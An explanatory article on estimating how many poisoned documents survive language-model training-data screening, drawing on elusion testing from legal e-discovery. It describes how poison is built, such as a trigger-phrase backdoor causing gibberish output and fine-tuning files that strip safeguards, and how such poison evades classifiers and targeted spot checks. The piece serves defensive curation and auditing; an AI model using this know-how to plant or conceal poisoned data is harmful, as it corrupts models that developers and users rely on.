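# Estimating how much poisoned training data survives screening with little human review

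## What is being estimated, and what litigation has to do with it

Data poisoning means planting documents in a language model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer does not want. Most of that data is copied from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison it. Curators, the people who assemble the data, have to remove the poison and then estimate how much they missed. They usually have to make this estimate after people have read a few hundred or a few thousand documents out of millions. Lawyers who search large document collections for lawsuits have argued over nearly the same estimate for more than a decade.

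### Poisoned documents and the screen

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a poisoning experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. To make each poisoned document, the researchers took up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary training document, then added a trigger phrase (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random word fragments. A few hundred such documents can be enough to make a model that otherwise writes normally produce gibberish when the phrase appears in a prompt.

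Anyone who read that document would notice something wrong with it, but other poison reads like the text around it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested short questions and answers, like those people post under web articles, that favour one of two rival companies such as Boeing and Airbus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. One of its texts is a fluent report of a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, the public web archive that many training corpora start from, stored 14 documents from the service's feed.

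The screen is the set of filters, classifiers and reviewers that decide which crawled documents to remove before a model is trained. Most of it is designed to improve quality, with little attention to poison. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, lists the steps with document counts. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents of plain text extracted from archived web pages. Rules then removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and a small classifier removed pages that were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates (exact copies first, then near-copies, then passages repeated across documents) reduced the number to 9.7 billion. A quality classifier scored these against examples of good text, and the developers used the scores and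 topic labels to choose the final training mix, which draws on 3.15 billion web documents.

The order of the steps varies between corpora. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies before applying its blocklist of web addresses. Removing the copies reduces the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the blocklist then reduces it to 39.1 billion.

A curator can add a step that specifically targets poison. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on Hindi-language models, describes several such detectors. One kind singles out words that cause a language model to assign a sentence a low probability. Another kind uses a model already trained on the suspect data and removes the documents whose internal representations in that model are statistical outliers.

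Even without a detector, ordinary filters remove a good deal of poison by accident. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through a standard set of rule, language and quality filters, only 5.5% of the pages survived. The survival rate was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, for pages with their natural comments, so the filters were removing pages with comments regardless of what the comments said.

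People read almost none of this training data. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, collected reading speeds from legal review, where the reader only has to decide whether a document bears on a case. Volunteers in a series of research exercises averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour, and one practitioner put the industry's norm at 50 to 60. At 50 an hour, a person could read a thousand documents in half a working week, but would need a thousand years of 2,000 working hours each to read 100 million.

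### The same problem in a lawsuit

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. Lawyers call this discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs it. The wording in force since December 2015, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, covers any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". The party that holds the documents has to find the relevant ones in its own email and files, which may mean searching more than a million documents.

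Lawyers use technology-assisted review because reading every document costs too much. Attorneys mark some documents as relevant or not, a classifier learns from the marks and ranks the rest, and people read the highest-ranked ones. Litigants have worked this way for over a decade, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, by the law firm Paul Hastings. It describes a recent ruling in which the court treated review by generative AI as another form of technology-assisted review. Nobody reads the documents at the bottom of the ranking, which Grossman and Cormack (2020) call the "null set" in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. A plainer name is the "discard pile".

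The other side will want to know how many relevant documents are in that pile, but it cannot look for itself. How much proof it can demand depends on the case. Oard and Webber explain that the law requires a reasonable and proportionate search and tolerates some misses. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports a June 2025 order that let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute what their lawyers had marked as relevant. In a case against LinkedIn, however, the court refused to compel an estimate of what the search had missed. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that one reason was that LinkedIn had already disclosed what the agreed protocol required. A party in litigation should still be ready to show that it missed little.

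With poisoned documents in the place of relevant ones, the arithmetic of the two problems is the same.

| | Litigation | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the search | Relevant documents | Poisoned documents |
| What the search picks out | The production, which goes to the other side | The flagged set, which the curator removes |
| What the search leaves behind | The discard pile, which goes no further | The accepted set, which trains the model |
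| A miss | A relevant document in the discard pile | A poisoned document in the accepted set |

In both fields, the sample has to come from the pile that contains the screen's misses. For litigators that is the pile they discard, but for curators it is the pile they keep. A curator who followed the legal procedure literally and sampled the discards would learn how many harmless documents the screen had wrongly removed, but nothing about the poison that got past it.

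Screening for poisoned data differs from document review in litigation in two ways. A poisoner may write specifically to fool a classifier, which employees seldom do when they write email. Similar documents also matter more in poisoning. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical search resemble one another and matter only marginally, so a lawyer who has found many of them can miss some of the rest without much loss. In the Anthropic experiment, the attack consisted of a few hundred documents built to one pattern, and their repetition caused the damage.

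### Four quantities and how they fit together

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are poisoned, measured before screening. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the screen catches. The elusion rate, a term from the legal literature, is the share of the accepted set that is poisoned. Multiplying the elusion rate by the size of the accepted set gives the residual count, the number of poisoned documents that reach the model.

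One identity ties the first three together:

**elusion rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) ÷ share of documents accepted**

Of N documents, N × prevalence are poisoned, and the screen misses a fraction 1 − recall of those. The size of the accepted set is N × the share accepted. Dividing the number of missed documents by this size cancels N, so the poisoned fraction of the accepted set is prevalence × (1 − recall) / the share accepted.

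If 100 of 10,000 documents are poisoned, prevalence is 1%. If a screen accepts half of the documents and catches 80 of the poisoned ones, its recall is 80%. The elusion rate is then 0.01 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4%, which is 20 poisoned documents among the 5,000 accepted.

If only 10 of the 10,000 are poisoned and the screen catches one, recall falls to 10%. The elusion rate is 0.001 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 0.18%, less than half of what it was. By this measure a nearly useless screen looks better than a decent one, because there was so little poison to miss. Grossman and Cormack give a more extreme example, a "vacuous review" of a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant. The review marks every document irrelevant and so finds nothing, yet its elusion rate is only 1%.

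Recall can also make a screen look better than it is. *Olmo 3*'s final mix contains about 1.2% of the web documents its developers started with. If they had picked those documents at random, they would have removed about 98.8% of any poison in the crawl, which is high recall, but poison would have made up the same share of the accepted set as of the crawl. The residual count would have dropped only because there were fewer documents of every kind.

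A real screen can do worse than random selection by this measure. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through a reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. The filters kept 13.0% of the poison and 8.7% of a raw sample of Common Crawl. Recall was therefore 87%, yet by the identity the elusion rate is 0.130 ÷ 0.087, or about 1.5, times the prevalence. The researchers attribute the gap to language, since only 28.1% of the raw sample was English and FineWeb's filters keep English. The accepted set would still contain a higher proportion of this poison than the crawl did.

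Grossman and Cormack conclude that elusion "by itself" is uninformative, which is right for a lawyer, who has to find most of the relevant documents that exist. Elusion is more useful to a curator, who can multiply it by the size of the accepted set to get the number of poisoned documents that reach the model, without knowing recall. If the screen misses nine poisoned documents, that number is nine whether it caught one or nine thousand others. The curator still needs recall to judge how well the screen works, because the next crawl may contain far more poison.

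### What a sample gives

The curator knows how many documents went into the screen and how many came out. The other terms in the identity are unknown, and estimating them without bias requires a random sample in which every document has the same chance of selection.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen documents from an accepted set of one million and find two that are poisoned. The point estimate, or single best guess, is that the whole set has the same poisoned share as the sample, 0.2%, which is 2,000 documents. Statisticians call this estimate unbiased because its average over endless repeated samples would equal the true rate. Any one sample can still give an estimate far from the true rate. Another 1,000 documents from the same set might have contained no poisoned documents, or five.

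For that reason a careful curator also gives an upper confidence bound, a figure computed from the sample by a method whose result falls below the true value at most a stated share of the time, commonly 5%. If reviewers find two poisoned documents in a sample of 1,000, the usual bound is the true rate at which a sample that size would contain two or fewer only 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.63%, or 6,300 documents in the million, provided the reviewers recognise poison when they see it. The 5% describes how the method performs over many uses, not the probability that this particular set holds more than 6,300 poisoned documents.

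When something is very rare, the upper bound can be far above the true value. Grossman and Cormack imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Almost certainly, none would say yes, and the 95% confidence interval for the whole country would then run from zero to about 57,000 people. The true figure is about 617 a day, and the survey would confirm only that a diagnosis on any given day is unlikely.

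### Two datasets and a thousand reviews

How much this hurts a curator depends on the size of the accepted set, as two hypothetical datasets show. The first is a web corpus of 100 million accepted documents, close to the 104 million in the small mix that *Olmo 3*'s developers used for experiments. The second is a fine-tuning set of 10,000 accepted records. Developers use such sets, which typically contain example requests with good answers, to train a model further after it has learned from the web.

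Each curator can pay for 1,000 human reviews. In each review, one person reads one document and marks it poisoned or clean. That is enough to check one document in 100,000 from the web corpus and one record in ten from the fine-tuning set. If 200 poisoned documents had passed screening in each case, they would make up one in 500,000 of the accepted web documents and one in 50 of the fine-tuning records. Neither curator knows whether the number is 200 or zero, and each has to choose which 1,000 documents to have reviewed.

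## The case for spot checks, and what they cannot show

The easiest way to use 1,000 reviews is on spot checks. A person reads some of the accepted documents and notes anything wrong, without a plan for turning the notes into an estimate. The documents may be the first few in a file, the ones a classifier scored as most suspicious, or a handful from one website.

### What curators have read in practice

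Most published spot checks look for poor text, not poison, but the problem of choosing what to read is the same. Later audits still copy the one in *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), in which 51 volunteers checked 205 single-language corpora from five public web datasets. For each corpus, a volunteer marked each of 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language, or not language. Translated pairs had an extra mark for wrong translations. In all, the volunteers read about 21,000 lines from datasets that hold more than 18 billion.

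The team chose lines at random, but it favoured the smallest corpora and the languages for which it could find speakers. It warns that its sample is therefore not an unbiased sample of any whole dataset.

Google researchers read less text per language when they built their own web corpus. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) report in *MADLAD-400* that two of them divided up 498 languages, most of which they could not speak, and looked at 20 documents in each. The team dropped 79 languages as a result. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the labels from Kreutzer and colleagues to text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, with a native speaker as annotator.

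The HPLT project, which publishes multilingual web corpora, has moved towards reading larger random samples. For its second release, described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025), it sampled 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls in each of 22 languages, mainly to learn which crawls gave the best text. For the third, described in *HPLT 3.0* (2025), speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 random documents each, 348 on average. The project published a 95% confidence interval for each kind of fault, which spot checks usually don't provide.

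A recent experiment compared several ways of choosing documents on one corpus. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, worked on the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. They made four selections of 300 documents:

- documents drawn at random from the whole corpus
- documents whose language the pipeline had identified with low confidence
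- documents on which several language identifiers disagreed
- documents with at least 100 near-copies

Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read the first 400 characters of each document and proposed rules for finding faulty ones. A native speaker then labelled samples of what the rules matched, without knowing which rule had produced them. The researchers also ran the same model as an agent that could query the corpus and choose its own 300 documents.

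### Why a small reading is worth doing

Spot checks take very little time or money. One of Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers, a native English speaker, checked 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes, although an unfamiliar language could take two hours of investigation. Each 300-document reading in the Slovak experiment cost a little over a dollar in model fees.

Checking 100 random lines can reveal very large failures. In 15 of the 205 corpora that Kreutzer and colleagues checked, the sample held no correct sentences. If even 3% of such a corpus had been usable, 100 random lines would have included at least one usable line about 95% of the time. The volunteers often did not need to know the language. On one dataset, people who did not speak a language agreed with a proficient speaker 79% of the time on whether a sentence was acceptable. The researchers sensibly recommend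 that everyone look at samples of a dataset before using or releasing it.

A better argument for reading is that people notice faults nobody thought to measure, while an automatic count covers only those someone has already defined. When Kudugunta and colleagues read their 20 documents per language, they found that in many South and Southeast Asian scripts the virama, a mark that attaches to a consonant, had been separated from its letter. They also found large amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages, and so much pornography in the Chinese data that a new blocklist removed 17% of the documents and 56% of the file size. They added the filters for the virama and the Chinese pornography after the reading. A curator looking for poison is in a similar position, since the attacker decides what the poison looks like and has no reason to reveal it.

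One discovery can also lead to a full count. The largest fault in the Slovak corpus was a machine-generated content farm spread over thousands of free web addresses on two hosting domains. It had passed FineWeb2's filters, and 86.6% of it would have passed stricter ones. Once the agent had noticed the two domains, it could count all 1,408,437 documents on them, or 5.32% of the corpus, without reading any more. The native speaker judged 14 of the 19 labelled documents from the farm defective. A curator who finds one poisoned page could similarly search the whole accepted set for its trigger phrase or web address and remove the matches.

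Reviewers can also choose to read where trouble is likely, and such a spot check may find more of it than a random sample of the same size. Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that a random sentence from mC4, one of the five datasets they examined, has a more than 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect. Most of the trouble was in small corpora. Much of the "Hawaiian" text, for example, was Twi, a language of Ghana. The researchers found that 72% of sentences were correct when they weighted every language equally, but 93% when they weighted languages by size, so a reader who sampled mC4 as a whole would probably have been reassured.

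The Slovak experiment provides an even clearer example. The low-confidence documents selected came from just 0.49% of the corpus and led to a rule that matched 1,717 pages of adult spam. A random sample of 300 documents from the whole corpus would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of those pages.

To choose spot checks well, a curator has to know something about where the data came from. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark that machine-learning researchers adopted from legal discovery, recommends starting with how people assembled the corpus. The benchmark consisted of internal records such as personnel files and tax forms, so an auditor could have expected it to contain personal data before reading any of it. With a web corpus, a curator worried about poison might begin with pages where strangers can post comments, or with sites that have recently changed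 owners. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large image dataset for about $60 by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

### Why a clean reading sets no limit on the rest

Suppose the curator of the web corpus has people read the 1,000 documents that a classifier scored as most suspicious, and they find no poison. The accepted set still has 99,999,000 unread documents, and the result puts no limit on how many of those are poisoned.

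Suppose reviewers read only the 1,000 documents that the classifier scores as most suspicious, and two versions of the corpus share those 1,000 documents. In one version, every other document is clean. In the other, an attacker has added 10,000 poisoned documents that the classifier scores as harmless. The reviewers would read the same documents in both cases and give the same answer. Even reading the top ten million documents would not help them tell the versions apart if all the poisoned documents ranked lower.

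A random sample does set a limit on the share of poisoned documents, because looking harmless doesn't lower a document's chance of selection. If a share p of a large corpus is poisoned, a random sample of n documents contains no poison with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, so a clean sample gives an upper confidence bound on p. Documents can have different chances of selection, but the curator has to know those chances and none can be zero. The chances are unknown when a reviewer opens documents because they look odd or happen to be at the top of a file.

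Reviewing only documents chosen for a particular trait can miss a large source entirely, as the Slovak content farm shows. None of its pages had 100 near-copies, so none could appear in the selection of heavily copied documents. A curator could have read all of the roughly 61,000 documents in that category without seeing a page from the farm, which made up more than 5% of the corpus. The model found the farm from each of the other three selections, and the random one would have contained about 16 of its pages on average.

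Checking a single source is just as risky. The farm was almost absent from crawls before 2022 but supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from 2023, so a curator's estimate of the problem would have depended on which crawl they opened.

Another drawback of reading the highest-scoring documents is that they may all show the same thing. When Šuppa and colleagues ranked a subsample of the corpus by the number of words on a profanity list, the top 300 documents all belonged to one family of adult spam, so a reviewer with time to read only those would just have confirmed that the list finds pornography.

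A curator can draw at random within a suspicious category, as the researchers did with their low-confidence documents. That gives a proper estimate for the category, which holds 0.49% of the corpus, but none for the rest. Similarly, their native speaker's labels show how often a document that matched a rule was faulty, but the researchers say they do not know what share of the faulty documents their rules catch.

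### What a hundred random documents can find

A small sample, even a random one, is likely to catch only common faults. If 1% of a corpus is bad, 100 randomly chosen documents are all clean with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the sample includes at least one bad document about 63% of the time. That chance drops quickly as the fault gets rarer.

| Share of documents that are bad | Chance that 100 random documents include at least one |
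|---|---|
| 10% | more than 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.00025% (250 in 100 million) | 0.025% |

The last row is close to the scale of the attack in Anthropic's experiment. A curator who read 100 random documents from the web corpus would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of encountering a poisoned one. Using all 1,000 reviews would raise the chance to 1 in 400.

If the same 250 poisoned documents were in the fine-tuning set of 10,000 records, they would make up 2.5% of it, and a random sample of 100 records would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues' quick scan of 100 sentences works well for the faults they were looking for, which often affected half a corpus or more, but poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus can be thousands of times rarer than that.

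These figures also assume that readers can recognise a bad document, and readers can differ widely. Of two people who read Czech text for *HPLT 3.0*, one marked 34% of it as unnatural and the other 1%. The published 95% interval for unnatural Czech text is 24% to 30%, which excludes both readers' figures. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement about what counts as unnatural. The project attributes this disagreement partly to vague guidelines.

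Poison is probably harder to judge than bad prose. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) reports a small pilot in which two of six informed readers picked out the single poisoned sentence among 100, though the researchers warn that the test is too small to support conclusions. Some output of a poisoning service may contain nothing for a reviewer to notice, since Zhang and colleagues' annotators found a defect in only 68% of the 322 Poison Fountain documents they checked by hand. A curator can correct a bound for the poison that reviewers overlook only after measuring how often they overlook it.

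### A hidden 1% in a fine-tuning file

A fine-tuning set is small enough that a curator might hope to find poison by reading a few records and following up anything strange. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a similar approach in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, using a language model as the auditor. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on data they upload. An attacker can use such a service to remove a model's safeguards, and the company wants to detect this before anyone uses the fine-tuned model.

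The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent. It could read the training file one record at a time and, depending on the test, could also question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests, or write code. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers prepared eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, and audited each one 20 times with each set of tools. They then set the alarm threshold so that no more than 1% of audits of harmless jobs would raise an alarm.

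In one of the attacks, 10 of the file's 1,000 records were adversarial and the rest were ordinary records from HelpSteer, a public dataset. The auditor had trouble finding this attack when it could only open individual records, because a few of them gave no sign of harm. Someone who opens 20 of the 1,000 records at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one adversarial record, and would still have to recognise it.

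Reading the most suspicious records first would not have helped either. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about a tenth of the HelpSteer data and none of the adversarial records. A reviewer who read everything it flagged would have seen around a hundred harmless records and no poisoned ones.

The researchers then gave the auditor a tool that went through the whole file. It split the file into blocks of 100 records and had a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, copy out any suspicious lines from each block. A second instance of that model wrote an overall summary, and the auditor received both the copied lines and the summary. With this tool, the auditor did find the hidden 1%.

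The published detection rates for each set of tools combine all eight attacks, so they do not show how much the tool helped with this attack.

| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected, with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Open single records | 23.1% |
| Open single records and question the models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole file | 43.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Adding the summaries more than doubled the detection rate, but the rates were unstable. One set of tools that included the summaries and lacked only the ability to run code detected just 4.2% of the attacks. Each rate was based on 100 audits of harmless jobs, so the 1% limit on false alarms allows only one, and one or two high scores for harmless jobs can move the threshold a long way. The harmless jobs also sometimes had harmful effects, since ordinary fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards,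 and Egler and colleagues think some of the false alarms were justified.

The finding about the hidden 1% is still useful to a curator with 10,000 records. Reading the whole file removes the risk that a sample misses the poison, so the only remaining question is whether the reader recognises it. If humans can review only a tenth of the file, the curator still has to choose which tenth.

The table below compares the main ways of choosing.

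| | What a curator can establish | What a curator cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Convenience reading** (the first documents in a file, one crawl, one website) | That a fault exists and what it looks like | How common the fault is, or any limit on what is in the unread documents |
| **Targeted reading** (high scores, odd statistics, suspect sources) | That a fault exists, with a better chance of finding a rare one if the aim is good; also its rate within the target, if the draw there is random | Anything about documents outside the target, where a careful attacker would try to be |
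| **Random reading** (every document has the same chance) | An unbiased estimate of the poisoned share and an upper bound on it, provided reviewers recognise poison | That rare poison is absent: 100 clean documents still leave an upper bound of about 3%, or 3 million documents in the web corpus |

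## The case for a random sample of what was accepted

A random sample of the accepted set lets a curator put an upper limit on the share that is poisoned. Lawyers run the same check on the documents they discard and call it an elusion test. A random sample takes no more reading than a spot check of the same size, and the curator needs no knowledge of the attack.

### How to run the test

The curator first freezes the accepted set, because the result applies only to the set that was sampled. Even removing duplicates afterwards can change the rate. Levine (2014), in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, imagines 500,000 documents, 20% of them relevant. If deduplication removes 350,000 irrelevant documents and 50,000 relevant ones, half of what remains is relevant. The curator also has to decide what counts as one document, since a web page and the comments under it could be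 one item or many.

Next, the curator chooses a sample size and draws that many documents at random from the whole set. Outsiders should not be able to predict the draw. If a pipeline picked documents by a fixed calculation on their text, an attacker who knew the calculation could write poison it would never pick.

Reviewers then read the whole sample and mark each document poisoned or clean. The curator should not change the sample size after seeing the results. Levine warns against planning to decide based on 400 documents, looking at the results, and then reading 600 more and deciding based on all 1,000.

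The curator now turns the number of poisoned documents into an upper confidence bound, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method. For x poisoned documents in a sample of n, the 95% upper bound is the rate p that solves this equation:

**P(x or fewer poisoned documents in n, if the true rate is p) = 0.05**

The left side comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. A computer solves for p by trial and error, and multiplying p by the size of the accepted set gives an upper bound on the residual count.

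Statisticians call this method exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The difference matters when what is being counted is rare. In one of Levine's examples, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 385. The familiar margin of plus or minus five percentage points would give a range from −4.22% to 5.78%, which includes impossible negative shares. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.17% to 2.32%. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a curator who needs only an upper limit can allow the full 5% at the upper end.

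### What a clean sample is worth

If reviewers find nothing, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. A random sample of n documents from a large set is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

When p is small, the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 is about 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p.

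For 1,000 clean reviews, the exact formula gives 0.299% and the shortcut gives 0.3%. In the web corpus of 100 million documents, the exact figure means an upper bound of about 299,000 poisoned documents, although the corpus may well contain none.

One poisoned document in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.47%, or 470,000 documents. Five would raise it to about 1.05%, or just over a million.

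The sample is a noticeable part of the small fine-tuning set, so the curator should replace the binomial with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite collection. If reviewers check 1,000 of 10,000 records and find no poison, the upper bound is 28 poisoned records, compared with 30 from the shortcut.

Once a collection is large, its size hardly affects the bound on the rate. Levine calculates that ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 277 clean documents from a collection of 2,000 and 298 from a collection of 100,000. A lawyer can therefore check a huge discard pile with a modest sample. A curator benefits less, because the harm depends on the number of poisoned documents. A thousand clean reviews bound the rate at 0.299% whether the corpus has one million documents or 100 million, but the bound on the number of poisoned documents rises from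 about 3,000 to 299,000.

### Why its defenders like it

Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed elusion to lawyers as a quality check like those manufacturers run on their products. A factory inspector often needs only good evidence that the share of faulty parts is below some limit, not the exact share. Roitblat also adopted the industrial accept-on-zero rule, under which the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

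The lawyer picks a maximum tolerable rate and a confidence level, which together determine the sample size. For a limit of 2% at 98% confidence, the size is ln 0.02 ÷ ln 0.98, or 194 documents, which Roitblat rounds up to 200. A limit of 0.01% at the same confidence requires 39,119 documents. If the sample contains a relevant document, the lawyer revises the search to catch others like it, draws a new sample, and repeats the process until a sample contains none.

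Roitblat argues that the biggest problem in any search is knowing what to look for, and that an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents the search left behind, tests whether the searchers knew this, along with everything else. A 1985 study by Blair and Maron supports the argument. It examined a lawsuit over a train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%, because they had not thought of all the words people used. Documents from the railway's side, for example, called the accident "the unfortunate incident". An elusion sample could have turned up such phrases, because its selection did not depend on anyone having thought of them.

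This argument is even stronger for poisoned data, because an attacker may be trying to evade the curator's searches. If an attacker has 10,000 documents in the web corpus, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one, regardless of which sites they are on or how a classifier scores them. The attacker can lower the chance of detection only by using fewer documents or fooling the reviewers.

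To keep this protection, the curator has to draw documents individually. Developers usually store a corpus in large files, and reading 1,000 consecutive documents from one file chosen at random would be quicker. Every document would still have the same chance of selection, but the sample would nearly always miss poison concentrated in a few files, and the formula for a clean sample would no longer apply.

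If reviewers recognise only a fraction s of the poison they read, the curator must divide the bound from a clean sample by s. Annotators found defects in Poison Fountain's documents 68% of the time. At that rate, the bound for the web corpus would rise from 299,000 documents to about 440,000.

Another dispute is over whether to measure results at all. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request after a "reasonable inquiry". Schieneman and Gricks (2013), in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, argue that in technology-assisted review this means checking the results by statistical sampling, since nobody knows in advance how well the process will work on a given collection. Grossman and Cormack disagreed. According to Roitblat's summary in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*,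 they think measuring each result is burdensome and can mislead, so lawyers should be able to rely on scientific studies of the method under certain conditions.

For poison screening, Schieneman and Gricks make the stronger argument. A published detection rate describes the attacks that the researchers tried, and the next attacker can try something else. But the two lawyers would not have chosen an elusion test. They prefer recall and call elusion potentially misleading, because it does not show what fraction of the relevant documents the search found.

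Schieneman and Gricks illustrate the problem with litigation over Biomet's hip implants. Biomet had used keywords to narrow 19.5 million documents, and a sample of the 15.6 million unselected ones gave an elusion rate (the share that were relevant) of 0.94%. The judge decided that a further search would cost too much for the "comparatively modest number of documents" it was likely to find. Schieneman and Gricks calculate that about 147,000 of the unselected documents were relevant, and that recall was at most about 61%.

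Courts have often accepted elusion tests. The law firm Sidley reports that a special master, an official who handles discovery disputes for a court, called the test "a standard quality assurance practice" and said a typical sample is 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a court that found an elusion test reasonable and proportional as a check on keywords the parties had agreed on.

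### Why estimating recall costs more

To estimate recall directly, a curator needs a random sample of poisoned documents, but there is no list of them. The only way to get this sample is to sample randomly from the whole collection before screening, discard the clean documents, and continue until enough poisoned ones turn up. The curator then checks what share of them the screen caught.

*Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, by Dimm, calculates how many documents must be reviewed to estimate recall. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or about 385 relevant documents, which Dimm rounds to 400. If the search had found 300 of those 400, estimated recall would be 75%, with an exact interval from 70.5% to 79.2%. Finding 400 relevant documents takes about 400/ρ reviews, where ρ is prevalence,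 so it takes 4,000 reviews at a prevalence of 10% and 40,000 at 1%. If one crawled document in 10,000 were poisoned, a curator would have to review about four million.

A small sample of the whole collection can give a recall figure that looks precise when it isn't. In Part I of ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* (technology-assisted review), the e-discovery specialist Lilith Bat-Leah imagines a random sample of 383 documents that contains only eight relevant ones, six of which the software has found. Estimated recall is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 35% to 97%. The interval is this wide because the recall estimate depends on only eight documents, whereas an elusion estimate uses every document in its sample.

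Some lawyers have tried to estimate recall more cheaply by sampling both the documents the search found and the ones it left behind, estimating the number of relevant documents in each group, and combining the two estimates. Schieneman and Gricks recommend this as more cost-effective when relevant documents are rare. Dimm replies that small uncertainties in the two estimates can become a large uncertainty in the recall estimate. In a simulation by Grossman and Cormack that Dimm cites, two samples totalling 770 documents gave recall estimates wrong by 25 points or more when prevalence was 1%. Dimm has also shown that one such method needs at least as large a sample as the direct method if the lawyer calculates the interval correctly.

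A lawyer can use an accept-on-zero test to check that recall is above some minimum, rather than estimate it. According to Dimm, this takes only about 12/ρ reviews, where ρ is the prevalence of relevant documents. The derivation starts with the elusion rate, which equals ρ × (1 − recall) ÷ the share of documents left behind. When relevant documents are rare, a good search leaves nearly everything behind, so that share is close to 1. If the minimum acceptable recall is 70%, the highest tolerable elusion rate is therefore about 0.3ρ.

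A pile with that rate produces n clean documents with probability (1 − 0.3ρ)ⁿ. Dimm allows a 2.5% chance that a search with only 70% recall will pass, so:

**(1 − 0.3ρ)ⁿ = 0.025**

**n = ln 0.025 ÷ ln(1 − 0.3ρ) ≈ 3.69 ÷ 0.3ρ ≈ 12.3/ρ**

At a prevalence of 1%, that is about 1,230 reviews instead of 40,000. The formula still requires the lawyer to know ρ, which is usually uncertain when relevant documents are rare. A curator can set a maximum elusion rate without assuming any prevalence, by choosing a limit on the residual count and dividing it by the size of the accepted set.

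### Dimm's objections

Although the accept-on-zero test is much cheaper, Dimm considers it useless in practice because it fails too many good searches. With a sample size of 12.3/ρ, a search with recall R passes with probability of about 0.025 raised to the power (1 − R) ÷ 0.3. The results are harsh:

| True recall | Chance of passing a test designed to reject 70% recall |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5% |
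| 80% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 94.4% | 50% |
| 99% | 88% |

A search with recall below about 94% is more likely to fail than pass. If the rule were instead that the search must have found at least 300 of 400 relevant documents, a search with 80% recall would pass more than 97.5% of the time.

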